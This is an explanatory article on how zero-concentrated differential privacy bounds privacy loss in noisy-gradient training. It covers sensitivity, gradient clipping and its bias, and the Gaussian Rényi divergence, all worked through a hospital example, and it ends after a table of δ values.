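# How zero-concentrated differential privacy adds up over noisy gradient steps in private training

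## Training with noisy gradients and what has to be proved

Private training fits a machine-learning model to personal data while limiting what anyone can later learn from the model about any one person in the data. Ordinary training sets no such limit. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) mentions an attack that recovered images from a facial recognition system. Much simpler models, such as a median, leak too. Some data point always minimises the loss that defines a one-dimensional median (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014, *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*), so publishing the median may reveal one person's exact value.

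The standard remedy is to add random noise during training. Training makes many small changes to the model's parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the data. The gradient of the loss gives the direction of each change. With enough Gaussian noise on every gradient, no single record has a clear effect on the result. Differential privacy is the mathematical framework for working out how much noise is enough. Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a variant from 2016, uses one number, ρ, to measure how much information about a record can leak. Each noisy gradient adds a small amount to the total ρ.

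### The algorithm

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the records, one per person, let θ be the vector of the model's d parameters, and let ℓ(θ; x) be the loss of the model on record x. Full-batch noisy gradient descent ("full-batch" because every step uses every record) starts from a θ₀ that does not depend on the data and repeats four operations T times, for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

1. Average the per-record gradients: gₜ = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(θₜ; xᵢ).
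2. Add noise: yₜ = gₜ + zₜ, where zₜ is a fresh draw from N(0, σ²I). In other words, each of the d coordinates gets its own independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ.
3. Take a step against the noisy gradient, to θₜ − ηyₜ, where η is the step size.
4. Project: if the step has left the set 𝒞 of permitted parameters, move to the nearest point of 𝒞. The result is θₜ₊₁.

The parameters after the last step are the trained model. Only the averaging in step 1 uses the data. Everything after it is arithmetic on numbers that already contain noise, which is important for the proof.

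Papers write this algorithm in slightly different ways, so their noise levels need converting before comparison. In *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021) add the noise to the parameters after the step and scale it by √(2η), so their σ is √(η/2) times the σ used here. Bassily and colleagues use the sum of the gradients instead of the average, so their noise is n times larger for the same run.

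Private training adds noise to the gradient at each step because one record's effect on an averaged gradient is far easier to bound than its effect on the finished parameters. Adding noise only once, to the finished parameters, looks simpler but requires a bound on how far one record can move them. Abadi and colleagues explain that no useful, tight bound is known in general, and noise set by a worst-case estimate would ruin the model.

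### Neighbouring datasets, (ε, δ) and privacy loss

Differential privacy compares runs of the same algorithm on two datasets, called neighbours, that differ in one person's record. The term has two common meanings. "Replace" neighbours have the same size n, but one person's record in the first is replaced by a different record in the second. "Add/remove" neighbours differ in size by one, because one of them includes a person the other leaves out. Comparing replace neighbours tests whether the output would look much the same if your record had been someone else's, while comparing add/remove neighbours tests whether it would look much the same if you had never taken part.

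*Zero-Concentrated Differential Privacy, Part 1*, a set of lecture notes by Brown and Tao (2026), says that theorists tend to use replace neighbours and practitioners add/remove. Replace neighbours usually make the theory simpler but treat the number of records, n, as public, which it almost never is in practice. Bassily and colleagues use replace neighbours, while Abadi and colleagues use add/remove. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of (ε, δ) for add/remove neighbours yields only (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) for replace neighbours, as *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows. A guarantee for replace neighbours carries over to add/remove with the same ε and δ, provided the algorithm accepts a blank record in place of a real one. Step 1 above divides by n without hiding its value, so replace neighbours suit it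 better.

An algorithm M with random output satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Whatever an output might lead someone to do or believe about you would have been nearly as likely with another person's record in place of yours. Apart from the allowance δ, the two probabilities can differ by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. The δ allows for rare failures and has to be very small. For example, an algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise withholds it, meets the definition with ε = 0. With n records and δ = 1/n, it exposes one person on average, which is why Abadi and colleagues want δ below 1/n. The probabilities come only from the algorithm's randomness. The data are fixed, and the inequality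 must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, however unrealistic.

Privacy loss describes the same comparison from the point of view of a single output y:

Z = log( Pr[M(D) = y] / Pr[M(D′) = y] ),

with probability densities in place of probabilities when the output is continuous. Imagine an attacker who knows that the dataset was either D or D′ and wants to decide which. The privacy loss is the strength of the evidence that y gives for D. An attacker who starts out at fifty-fifty ends up 52.5 per cent sure of D after an output with loss 0.1, and 73 per cent sure after one with loss 1. A loss of zero leaves the attacker where they began, and a negative loss points towards the wrong dataset.

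The loss Z is random because y is random, so the guarantee limits how often Z is large. If Z is at most ε except with probability δ, for every pair of neighbours, then the algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, note that the converse also holds, with slightly weaker parameters.

### Who the attacker is

Abadi and colleagues aim to protect each training record from an adversary who knows the whole training procedure, has the model's parameters and may control all the other records. This last assumption is plausible when many volunteers supply the data. The standard proof also assumes that the adversary sees the noisy gradient from every step, but not the noise itself, the exact average gradients or the protected record.

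Some systems do face this attacker. In federated training, separate machines send their updates to a central server, and the "practical adversary" in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) is an eavesdropper who sees exactly the noisy averaged update of each round. More often, a developer publishes only the final model. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) calls an attacker with access to the parameters throughout training "full state" and one who sees only the finished weights "hidden state".

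Proving the guarantee against the stronger attacker is easier, and the result also covers the weaker attacker. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), the theory assumes release of all the intermediate models because nobody knows how to prove guarantees otherwise. This describes the usual practice for neural networks well, but it is a little too strong in general, since Chourasia and colleagues had already proved a better bound for final-model release with smooth, strongly convex losses. The guarantee carries over to the weaker attacker because anyone who has θ₀, the step size and the noisy gradients can replay steps 3 and 4 to recover every intermediate model, including the last. This replay doesn't use the data again, so it is post-processing and adds no privacy loss.

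The proof must show that all T noisy gradients, taken together as one output, satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for some stated ε. The trained model then has the same guarantee.

### Why a thousand steps are harder than one

Suppose a hospital trains a small model on the records of its patients, with these settings:

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Records | n | 10,000 |
| Largest length of any one record's gradient | L | 1 |
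| Parameters | d | 10,000 |
| Steps | T | 1,000 |
| Noise variance per coordinate, on the average gradient | σ² | 0.0002 |
| Failure probability | δ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Neighbours | | replace |

All the calculations that follow use these numbers as an example. The δ is a hundred times smaller than 1/n, so the record-publishing algorithm above would expose anyone in only about one run in a hundred. A typical noise vector has length σ√d = √2 ≈ 1.41, while the average gradient has length at most 1, so the noise in any one step is usually larger than the gradient. Training can still make progress because the errors of many steps partly cancel.

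The noise also averages out over many steps for the attacker. One patient's gradient has length at most 1, so its share of the average has length at most 0.0001. The noise in any given direction has standard deviation √0.0002 ≈ 0.0141, about 141 times as much, so a single noisy gradient reveals almost nothing about the patient. If the parameters never moved, however, a thousand steps would give the attacker a thousand noisy copies of the same average. Averaging those copies would divide the standard deviation of the noise by √1,000 ≈ 31.6, leaving about 0.00045, only four and a half times the patient's largest possible share. After 20,000 steps the two would be equal.

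In the worst case, the change in parameters between steps doesn't protect a patient. The attacker knows θₜ at every step and can compute the other patients' gradients there and subtract them, leaving one patient's gradient plus noise. That gradient can point the same way at every step. With a linear loss it always does, because the gradient doesn't depend on θ.

Releasing statistics repeatedly is a general problem for private data analysis. Steinke gives the example of an employer who pays for health benefits and therefore sees how many staff are receiving treatment for cancer. A single count identifies nobody, but if the count goes up on the day you are hired, the counts before and after together reveal your diagnosis.

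Each query in training also depends on the answers to earlier ones. The noise in one step affects where the next step evaluates the gradient, and so how much a given patient's record matters there. This is called adaptive composition. When the analyses are fixed in advance and each has independent noise, the total privacy loss is a sum of independent terms, and probability theory has good tools for such sums. In an adaptive run the terms are no longer independent, so the proof needs a different argument. It also needs a bound on one record's effect that holds at every θ the run might reach, because the noise makes the path unpredictable.

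Adding up the ε of a thousand steps gives a valid guarantee, but usually one too weak to be useful. Most work on private training since 2010 has aimed at a stronger guarantee.

### From noisy SGD to zCDP

Bassily and colleagues credit Williams and McSherry with the first study of gradient descent with noisy updates. In 2014 they determined, up to logarithmic factors, how accurate private training can be for convex losses with bounded gradients. Their algorithm is a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a random part of the data, in this case one record per step. It runs for n² steps, which would be 100 million for the hospital. For parameters in a set of diameter 1 and gradients of length at most 1, the total loss over all records exceeds the minimum by roughly √d/ε. Bassily and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, and the best earlier methods for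 general convex losses had an error √n times larger. They also noted that using the full gradient in every step would be equally accurate but take n times as long.

Their privacy proof used the 2010 "strong composition" theorem of Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, under which ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. They first had to convert each step's Gaussian noise into an (ε, δ) guarantee, then combine those into an overall (ε, δ) guarantee. Each conversion bounds the rare, large values of the privacy loss, and each adds a logarithmic factor to the noise. Steinke calls this kind of double conversion redundant, since one bound at the end should be enough.

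Three papers in 2016 found ways to add up the privacy loss over all the steps before converting the total to an (ε, δ) guarantee. In March, Dwork and Rothblum (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proposed tracking the whole distribution of the privacy loss. Their definition requires the loss to have a small mean and tails around that mean no heavier than a Gaussian's. They showed that the total loss from several releases with Gaussian noise is exactly Gaussian, and gave its mean and variance. This calculation is impossible under (ε, δ)-differential privacy alone, because the definition allows an infinite loss with probability δ.

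Bun and Steinke followed in May with zCDP. They replaced the two conditions on the mean and the fluctuations with one condition on the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and reduced the guarantee to the single parameter ρ. Under zCDP, a computation on a private output that never uses the data again cannot weaken the guarantee, whereas under Dwork and Rothblum's definition it can, by up to a constant factor. This is convenient for noisy gradient descent, because the trained model is itself the result of such a computation.

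Then in July Abadi and colleagues applied the method to neural networks, whose losses are not convex and whose gradients have no natural upper limit. They shortened any per-record gradient that exceeded a fixed length (clipping) and computed each step on a random subset of the data. They tracked the privacy loss with the moments accountant, which adds up its exponential moments from step to step. In their example of 10,000 steps on random samples of 1 per cent of the data, with δ = 10⁻⁵, strong composition gives ε ≈ 9.34 and the moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26. The run and its noise are the same in both cases, but the better proof lowers the factor e^ε from about 11,000 to about 3.5. Researchers later recognised the moments accountant as a calculation with Rényi divergences, so it is closely related to zCDP.

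The two methods differ when gradients are computed on random subsets of the data, and there zCDP is weaker. Without random subsets, zCDP is hard to improve on for gradients with Gaussian noise, because Bun and Steinke's defining inequality is then exactly tight. Researchers still use it this way. The method in *When to spend privacy* (October 2026) adds Gaussian noise to each gradient query and tracks privacy loss in ρ, there called the "privacy charge".

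## How Lipschitz losses and clipping limit one person's effect on a gradient

The noise in each training step has to hide the effect of one patient's record on the average gradient, so the privacy proof starts by limiting that effect. Sensitivity, written Δ, is the largest distance that changing one record can move the average. For the hospital it is 0.0002, about one seventieth of the noise in any one direction. The derivation assumes only that no record's gradient is longer than some known limit, which the training algorithm has to enforce if the loss doesn't guarantee it.

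### From the loss to the sensitivity

A loss is L-Lipschitz if moving the parameters by some distance changes the loss on any record by at most L times that distance:

|ℓ(θ; x) − ℓ(θ′; x)| ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖ for all permitted θ and θ′ and every possible record x.

The length of the gradient is the rate at which the loss rises in its steepest direction, so no record's gradient can be longer than L.

Now take two replace neighbours that agree on every record except one, which is x in the first dataset and x′ in the second. Compute both average gradients at the same θ. The other n − 1 terms are identical and cancel, which leaves

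g − g′ = (1/n)(∇ℓ(θ; x) − ∇ℓ(θ; x′)).

Each gradient on the right has length at most L, and the difference between two vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so ‖g − g′‖ ≤ 2L/n. The two sides are equal when both gradients have length L and point in opposite directions. With L = 1 and n = 10,000, the hospital's Δ is 2/10,000 = 0.0002.

For add/remove neighbours, one dataset lacks the record. If both averages still divide by the same n, they differ by (1/n)∇ℓ(θ; x), which has length at most L/n, or 0.0001 for the hospital. This bound is smaller than the one for replacing a record, but the run is no more private, because replacing a record means removing one and adding another.

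The derivation compares the two averages at the same θ, although separate runs on the two datasets would probably have reached different parameters by step 500. The comparison still works because the proof holds fixed the noisy gradients the attacker has already seen. Those gradients determine θₜ, whichever dataset produced them, so at step t the proof only needs to bound the distance between the two averages at that θₜ. Since the bound 2L/n holds at every permitted θ, later steps can depend on earlier ones in any way.

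The limit L must also cover every possible record, including ones the hospital has never seen. The length of the longest gradient in the data cannot serve as L, because it depends on the patient who produced that gradient, and a replacement record could produce a longer one.

### A loss with a known limit and a loss without one

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will return within a month. The outcome is y = +1 or −1, and the patient's features form a vector x. The loss is log(1 + exp(−y⟨θ, x⟩)), where ⟨θ, x⟩ is the sum of the features weighted by the parameters θ. Its gradient is −s·y·x, where s = 1/(1 + exp(y⟨θ, x⟩)) lies between 0 and 1. The gradient is therefore never longer than x, so L equals the largest permitted length of a feature vector. If the hospital shrinks any feature vector longer than 1 to length 1, then L = 1 for every θ. Bassily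 and colleagues give the same limit for the hinge loss of support vector machines.

The limit has to hold for the gradient the computer actually calculates. *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) deals with training on encrypted data, where a polynomial approximates the derivative of the loss. If the polynomial can be off by up to e, the bound on the derivative has to grow by e, and the larger bound holds only while ⟨θ, x⟩ stays in the interval where the polynomial is that accurate.

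Linear regression with squared loss, ½(⟨θ, x⟩ − y)², has no fixed limit on the length of its gradient, (⟨θ, x⟩ − y)x. Suppose x has length at most 1 and y lies between −1 and 1. At θ = 0 the gradient has length at most 1, but at a θ of length 100 it can reach 101, and this maximum grows with the length of θ. Every strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola, also has unbounded gradients. *Proactive DP* (2021) cites this as a reason why private training cannot simply assume bounded gradients.

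One fix is to keep the parameters in a bounded set, as the projection in step 4 does. In a ball of radius R, the squared-loss gradient above has length at most R + 1, so L is 2 for R = 1 and 11 for R = 10. The noise needed for the same level of privacy grows in proportion to L, but too small a ball may exclude the best model.

How one bounds the data matters even more. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (Marchis and Loh, 2025) gives an error bound for squared loss when each feature, rather than the whole feature vector, has size at most 1. A vector of d such features can have length √d, so the gradient can reach √d + dR. With 10,000 parameters and R = 1, that is 10,100, compared with 2 when the whole vector has length at most 1.

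Restricting the parameters to a bounded set gives a finite Lipschitz constant L for any loss whose gradient changes at a limited rate. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023) warn in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* that this L is usually far too large to be useful. For neural networks, there is often no usable value. Chen, Wu and Hong (2020) explain in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* that computing L means finding the worst case over all records and all pairs of parameter settings.

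### Clipping each gradient

Clipping enforces the limit directly. Choose a length C and replace each record's gradient g by

clip(g, C) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖).

With C = 1, clipping scales a gradient of length 5 down to length 1 without changing its direction, and leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged. Every clipped gradient has length at most C, so the derivation above holds with C in place of L. The sensitivity of the average is 2C/n for replace neighbours and C/n for add/remove neighbours with a fixed divisor. These bounds hold even if the loss is non-convex or has no Lipschitz constant.

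The clipping has to come before the averaging. If the code averages first and then clips the result to length C, one record could move the result from one side of the ball of radius C to the other, so the sensitivity is 2C, as *DataGuard* (2026) notes for clipping a whole batch. For the hospital that would be 2 instead of 0.0002. Clipping each record separately is slower, because standard software computes the gradient of a whole batch at once. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training, computing the separate gradients is the slowest part of DP-SGD (private stochastic gradient descent with clipping).

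*Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) shows that when a model's prediction is a weighted sum with the parameters as weights, clipped training is identical to unclipped training on a modified loss. For squared loss and feature vectors of length 1, the modified loss is the usual parabola while the prediction error is below C and a straight line of slope C beyond that, so clipping turns a loss with no Lipschitz constant into one with constant C. For a neural network there may be no such modified loss, but the sensitivity bound is the same.

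### The bias that clipping introduces

The average of clipped gradients is biased, and even without noise it can point the wrong way. Chen and colleagues give an example with three records, −3, −3 and 9, and a single parameter θ whose optimal value is their mean, 1. The loss on a record a is ½(θ − a)², so the gradients at θ = 1 are 4, 4 and −8, which average to zero. Clipping with C = 1 changes them to 1, 1 and −1, which average to ⅓, so the next step moves θ away from the optimum. The clipped gradients cancel only at θ = −2.5, close to the median of the data, because clipping reduces the influence of the outlier, 9.

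Averaging over more records reduces random error, but *Private training in quantum machine learning* (2026) points out that clipping bias stays the same however large the batch. Over a training run, privacy noise in successive steps partly cancels, while the bias can push in the same direction at every step.

Let s be the typical distance between one record's gradient and the average gradient, and let C be the clipping threshold. Koloskova and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, clipped training can stall where the true gradient still has length of order min(s, s²/C). They also proved that no analysis can improve on this without further assumptions, and that the result covers private training. Clipping the full average gradient instead affects only the speed of training, not where it ends, but privacy requires clipping each record's gradient.

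Clipping may bias training less on real gradients than in the worst case. Chen and colleagues proved that if the gradients are spread symmetrically around their average, the expected step after clipping still points broadly in the right direction. In their experiments on two real datasets, the gradients became nearly symmetric soon after training began. They also proposed adding noise before clipping, which provably reduces the bias for any distribution but makes each step more variable.

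The bias affects people unequally, though. Koloskova and colleagues cite measurements by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which under-represented classes had longer gradients. Clipping shortens longer gradients more, so at the hospital it would probably harm patients with rare conditions more than others.

### Losses with a very large worst case

Clipping is also useful when the Lipschitz constant L is finite but enormous. Lowy and Razaviyayn (2022), in *Private Stochastic Optimization with Large Worst-Case Lipschitz Parameter*, describe a linear regression with one feature and one response, both drawn from normal distributions with variance at most 1, truncated at ±10¹⁰. The most extreme possible records make L at least 10²⁰, although the root-mean-square gradient is at most 5. Noise scaled to L would overwhelm the gradients to protect against records that almost never occur.

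They therefore use a moment of the gradient lengths instead of the worst case. For some k of at least 2, let Mₖ be the k-th root of the average of ‖∇ℓ‖ᵏ, using each record's longest gradient over all permitted θ. In the example, M₄ is at most 8 and M₈ is at most 14. Clipping to length C adds a bias of at most Mₖᵏ/((k − 1)Cᵏ⁻¹). A larger C lowers this bound, but it also increases the sensitivity, and therefore the noise, in proportion to C.

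The best clipping threshold C balances noise against bias. With parameters in a set of diameter 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, noise adds about C√d/(εn) to the average loss and bias adds about Mₖᵏ/Cᵏ⁻¹. They are equal at C = Mₖ(εn/√d)^(1/k), where the error is about Mₖ(√d/(εn))^(1 − 1/k). Asi, Liu and Tian (2024) proved in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* that an algorithm can reach this rate up to logarithmic factors, plus an error of order M₂/√n from having only a sample of the population. This rate nearly matches a known lower bound.

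For the hospital's n and d and an ε of 1, √d/(εn) is 0.01. The factor in front of the moment is 0.1 for k = 2 and about 0.03 for k = 4, compared with 0.01 in front of L for a Lipschitz loss. The larger factor is well worth accepting because it multiplies a moment of 8 instead of an L of 10²⁰. If the moment assumption is wrong, the model may be poor, but clipping still bounds the sensitivity, so the privacy guarantee holds.

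These results depend on how zCDP, or (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds up many noisy steps. In *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, Lowy (2026) shows that noisy clipped gradients are suboptimal under the stricter definition with δ = 0. He changes the loss instead, replacing a convex loss f with its "Lipschitz extension" f_C(θ) = min over θ′ of f(θ′) + C‖θ − θ′‖, which never rises faster than C per unit of distance and never exceeds f. With δ = 0, the best achievable private error contains d/(εn) instead of √d/(εn). For the hospital at ε = 1, d/(εn) is 1, so the guarantee is almost uninformative.

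### Choosing the clipping length and shape

It is less clear how much the exact choice of C matters. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) calls DP-SGD notoriously sensitive to it. But Bombari and Mondelli tried many combinations of C and number of steps on a simple model with a random fixed first layer and on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They found that a wide range of small values of C worked about equally well as long as training ran longer.

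When the clipping threshold C is smaller than every gradient's norm, halving C halves both the clipped gradients and the noise, so doubling the step size gives exactly the same run. Changing C without changing the step size or number of steps has large effects. So does setting C far above the typical gradient norm, because the noise grows with C while the gradients stay the same.

Ordinary clipping allows the same length in every direction, although gradients tend to be longer in some directions than in others. *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual ball-shaped clipping region with an ellipsoid that allows more length where gradients are usually long. It also adds more noise in those directions and less in the others, so that the total noise stays the same. The method estimates the ellipsoid's shape from noisy gradients released in earlier steps,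 which is post-processing and adds no privacy loss.

In their tests on nine datasets, accuracy rose from 60.9 to 62.2 per cent on ImageNette, a small image collection, at ε = 8. It rose by 0.5 percentage points on one language task and by less than 0.3 on the other seven datasets. The gains on all four language tasks were within the reported spread of the results. Reshaping the clipping ball seems to remove some of the bias, but to recover little of the accuracy lost to privacy overall.

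Another approach is to build a network that limits the length of its gradients by design. *StraightDP* (2026), a paper on training image generators privately, describes earlier work by Béthune and colleagues on networks with a known Lipschitz constant, which need no clipping. Such networks can represent fewer functions, and the standard transformer attention layer has no Lipschitz constant. *StraightDP* instead limits the size of the values that pass between layers. This limit improved private training by itself, and it helped more as the noise increased.

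### Mistakes that break or inflate the bound

The derivation assumed that changing one record changes one term of the sum. Batch normalisation, common in neural networks, violates this assumption. It rescales the values inside the network using the mean and variance of the whole batch, so one patient's record alters every other patient's gradient. Clipping still limits each gradient to C, but all n terms may change by up to 2C each, so the bound on the average rises from 2C/n to 2C. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that layer, group and instance normalisation are safe because they use only one record at a time. Group normalisation was the most common choice among the medical studies covered by *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025).

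The same problem can arise before training starts. If the hospital standardises each feature with the mean and variance of its own patients, every processed record depends on every patient. The hospital would first have to release the mean and variance with noise, then add the privacy loss from that release to the loss from training.

Dividing by a random number of records is a subtler error. Suppose a batch contains m records, and the code divides by m to get an average clipped gradient a. Adding a record with clipped gradient g changes the average by (g − a)/(m + 1), because the new record also reduces the weight of the others. This change can have length up to 2C/(m + 1), about twice the add/remove bound. The size of a random mini-batch varies, and the effect is large when m is small. Going from one record to two can move the average by C. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (2024) therefore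 requires a fixed divisor, such as the expected batch size. The code for *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* follows this rule and counts every record outside the batch as a zero gradient.

A regulariser is a penalty on large parameters, such as (λ/2)‖θ‖², whose gradient is λθ. This gradient doesn't depend on the data, so it is the same for both neighbours and cancels in g − g′. Some formulations include the penalty in each record's loss, which Bassily and colleagues note may increase the Lipschitz constant. With λ = 0.1 and a θ of length 10, the penalty's gradient has length 1, so the hospital's L would go from 1 to 2. The hospital would then add twice the noise, which keeps the guarantee valid but needlessly loses accuracy. If the code also clips after adding the penalty, it shortens the penalty by a different amount for each record. The simplest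 solution is to clip and average the data gradients, add the noise, and only then add λθ.

### People with several records

So far each patient has had one record. If a patient has k records, replacing that person changes k terms of the sum, and the sensitivity becomes 2kL/n, or 2kC/n with clipping. If the hospital's 10,000 records were visits, with up to five per patient, Δ would be 0.001 instead of 0.0002. The zCDP privacy loss of a step grows with the square of the sensitivity, so with the same noise it would be 25 times as large for a whole patient as for one visit.

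In full-batch training, all k of a person's records appear at every step. With random mini-batches, they rarely all appear in the same batch, so the penalty can be smaller. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (2024) calculates the guarantee from the probability of each possible number of the person's records appearing in a batch.

The hospital can avoid the factor k by clipping per person. It averages the gradients of each patient's visits, clips the average to length C, and divides the sum over patients by N, the fixed number of patients. The sensitivity is then 2C/N, however many visits anyone has made. Because N is smaller than the number of visits, the noise is larger than it would be for protecting single visits.

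Researchers call this user-level privacy. Lowy (2026) extends the moment-based results to it in *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails*. The algorithm reaches the best possible error, up to logarithmic factors, and needs only about 1/ε people.

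## The zCDP cost of one noisy gradient step

Releasing one noisy gradient satisfies ρ-zCDP with ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), where Δ is the gradient's sensitivity and σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. For the hospital, ρ is 0.0001. The formula follows from a short calculation with two Gaussian distributions and gives the smallest valid ρ.

### Rényi divergence and the definition of zCDP

Let P be the distribution of a step's output on one dataset and Q its distribution on a neighbouring dataset, with densities p and q. For any order α above 1, the Rényi divergence is

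D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log ∫ p(y)^α q(y)^(1−α) dy.

The Rényi divergence D_α(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they become more different. An algorithm satisfies ρ-zCDP if D_α(P‖Q) ≤ ρα for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every α above 1, where P and Q are its output distributions on the two datasets. The bound must also hold with P and Q swapped, because swapping them can change the divergence.

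The same definition has a second form in terms of the privacy loss Z = log(p(y)/q(y)), where y is an output drawn from P. The integrand equals p · (p/q)^(α−1), so the integral is the average of exp((α − 1)Z). With t = α − 1, the condition becomes

E[exp(tZ)] ≤ exp(t(t + 1)ρ) for every t > 0.

Steinke uses this moment form as the definition. The right-hand side is what E[exp(tZ)] would equal if Z were Gaussian with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. An algorithm is therefore ρ-zCDP when each of these exponential moments of its privacy loss is at most that Gaussian's.

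The order α sets how much weight rare, revealing outputs get. As α falls towards 1, the divergence approaches the average privacy loss, and as α grows without limit, it approaches the largest possible loss. Suppose a step produces some revealing output with probability 1 in 10,000 on the real data, and e⁵ ≈ 148 times less often when another record replaces the patient's. The loss is 5 on that output and almost zero otherwise. The average loss is only 0.0004, but the divergence is 0.015 at order 2, 0.58 at order 3 and 1.9 at order 4, and it keeps rising towards 5. The ratio of the divergence to its order is largest near α = 5, where it is about 0.54, so the step is 0.54-zCDP.

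If an output can occur on one dataset but never on its neighbour, its privacy loss is infinite and no finite ρ holds. zCDP therefore excludes the algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability δ. Dwork and Rothblum note that their own definition also excludes many algorithms that privately test whether the data are safe to use, then release a result that is private only if the test was right.

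### The divergence between two Gaussians

On one dataset the noisy gradient has distribution N(μ, σ²I), where μ is the exact average gradient. On the neighbouring dataset it has distribution N(ν, σ²I). Both densities have the same constant in front, so in the integrand p^α q^(1−α) the constant appears once and the exponent is

−[α‖y − μ‖² + (1 − α)‖y − ν‖²] / (2σ²).

Completing the square in y turns the bracket into

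‖y − m‖² − α(α − 1)‖μ − ν‖², where m = ν + α(μ − ν).

The first term makes the integrand a Gaussian density centred at m, which integrates to 1. The second term doesn't depend on y, so the whole integral equals exp(α(α − 1)‖μ − ν‖²/(2σ²)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives

D_α = α‖μ − ν‖² / (2σ²).

At each order, the divergence depends most on outputs near m. At order 2, m is as far from μ as ν is, but on the opposite side. At order 10, m is ten times as far from ν as μ is. Higher orders therefore depend on outputs further out in the tail, where the evidence for the first dataset is stronger.

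The divergence is a straight line in α, which is why Bun and Steinke chose the bound ρα for their definition. For a gradient step, the distance ‖μ − ν‖ is at most Δ = 2L/n, so

ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) = 2L²/(n²σ²).

With L = 1, n = 10,000 and σ² = 0.0002, the hospital's ρ is 2/(10⁸ × 0.0002) = 0.0001. Doubling σ or the number of patients divides ρ by four.

The number of parameters, d, does not appear in the formula. The noise has a component in each of the 10,000 coordinates, but the two distributions differ only along the line from ν to μ. Noise perpendicular to that line has the same distribution on both datasets, so it doesn't help an attacker tell them apart. It still harms accuracy because it moves the parameters.

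For add/remove neighbours, Δ is half as large, so ρ is a quarter as large, 0.000025. By the same square rule, the privacy loss parameter for a group of k people is k²ρ. With the earlier ρ of 0.0001, that is 0.0004 for a couple who are both patients. The k² rule holds for any ρ-zCDP algorithm, whatever noise it uses, as Chen, Pandey and Awan (2026) recall in *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy*.

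### The privacy loss of a Gaussian step

Write the output as y = μ + z, where z is the noise. The privacy loss is then

Z = (‖y − ν‖² − ‖y − μ‖²)/(2σ²) = ‖μ − ν‖²/(2σ²) + ⟨z, μ − ν⟩/σ².

The first term is a constant, equal to ρ when the two averages are Δ apart, the maximum distance. The second is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is Gaussian with mean zero and variance ‖μ − ν‖²/σ², which equals 2ρ at that distance. The privacy loss of the step then has the distribution N(ρ, 2ρ).

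When the privacy loss Z = ln(p/q) is Gaussian, its variance must be twice its mean. For any pair of distributions p and q with finite loss, the average of exp(−Z) under p is ∫ p · (q/p) = ∫ q = 1. If Z is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, that average is exp(−m + v/2), which equals 1 only when v = 2m. The mean alone therefore determines the distribution of a Gaussian step's privacy loss.

The exponential moments of N(ρ, 2ρ) are exp(tρ + t²ρ) = exp(t(t + 1)ρ), so the zCDP condition holds with equality at every order. If two neighbouring datasets give averages closer together than Δ, the loss is distributed as N(ρ′, 2ρ′) for some ρ′ < ρ, and the condition holds with strict inequality.

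For the hospital, the privacy loss from one step has mean 0.0001 and standard deviation 0.0141, so the step's output is more likely under the wrong dataset almost half the time. An attacker who makes the best possible guess between the two datasets after one step is right 50.3 per cent of the time.

### Why one (ε, δ) pair cannot describe the step

The Gaussian loss has no upper limit, so the step doesn't satisfy ε-differential privacy with δ = 0 for any ε. Each positive δ gives a different ε. Steinke proves that the smallest δ for a given ε is

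δ(ε) = Φ̄((ε − ρ)/√(2ρ)) − e^ε · Φ̄((ε + ρ)/√(2ρ)),

where Φ̄(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds x. For the hospital's step this gives:

| ε | Smallest δ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0056 |
| 0.01 | 0.0020 |
| 0.03 | 0.00009 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000007 |

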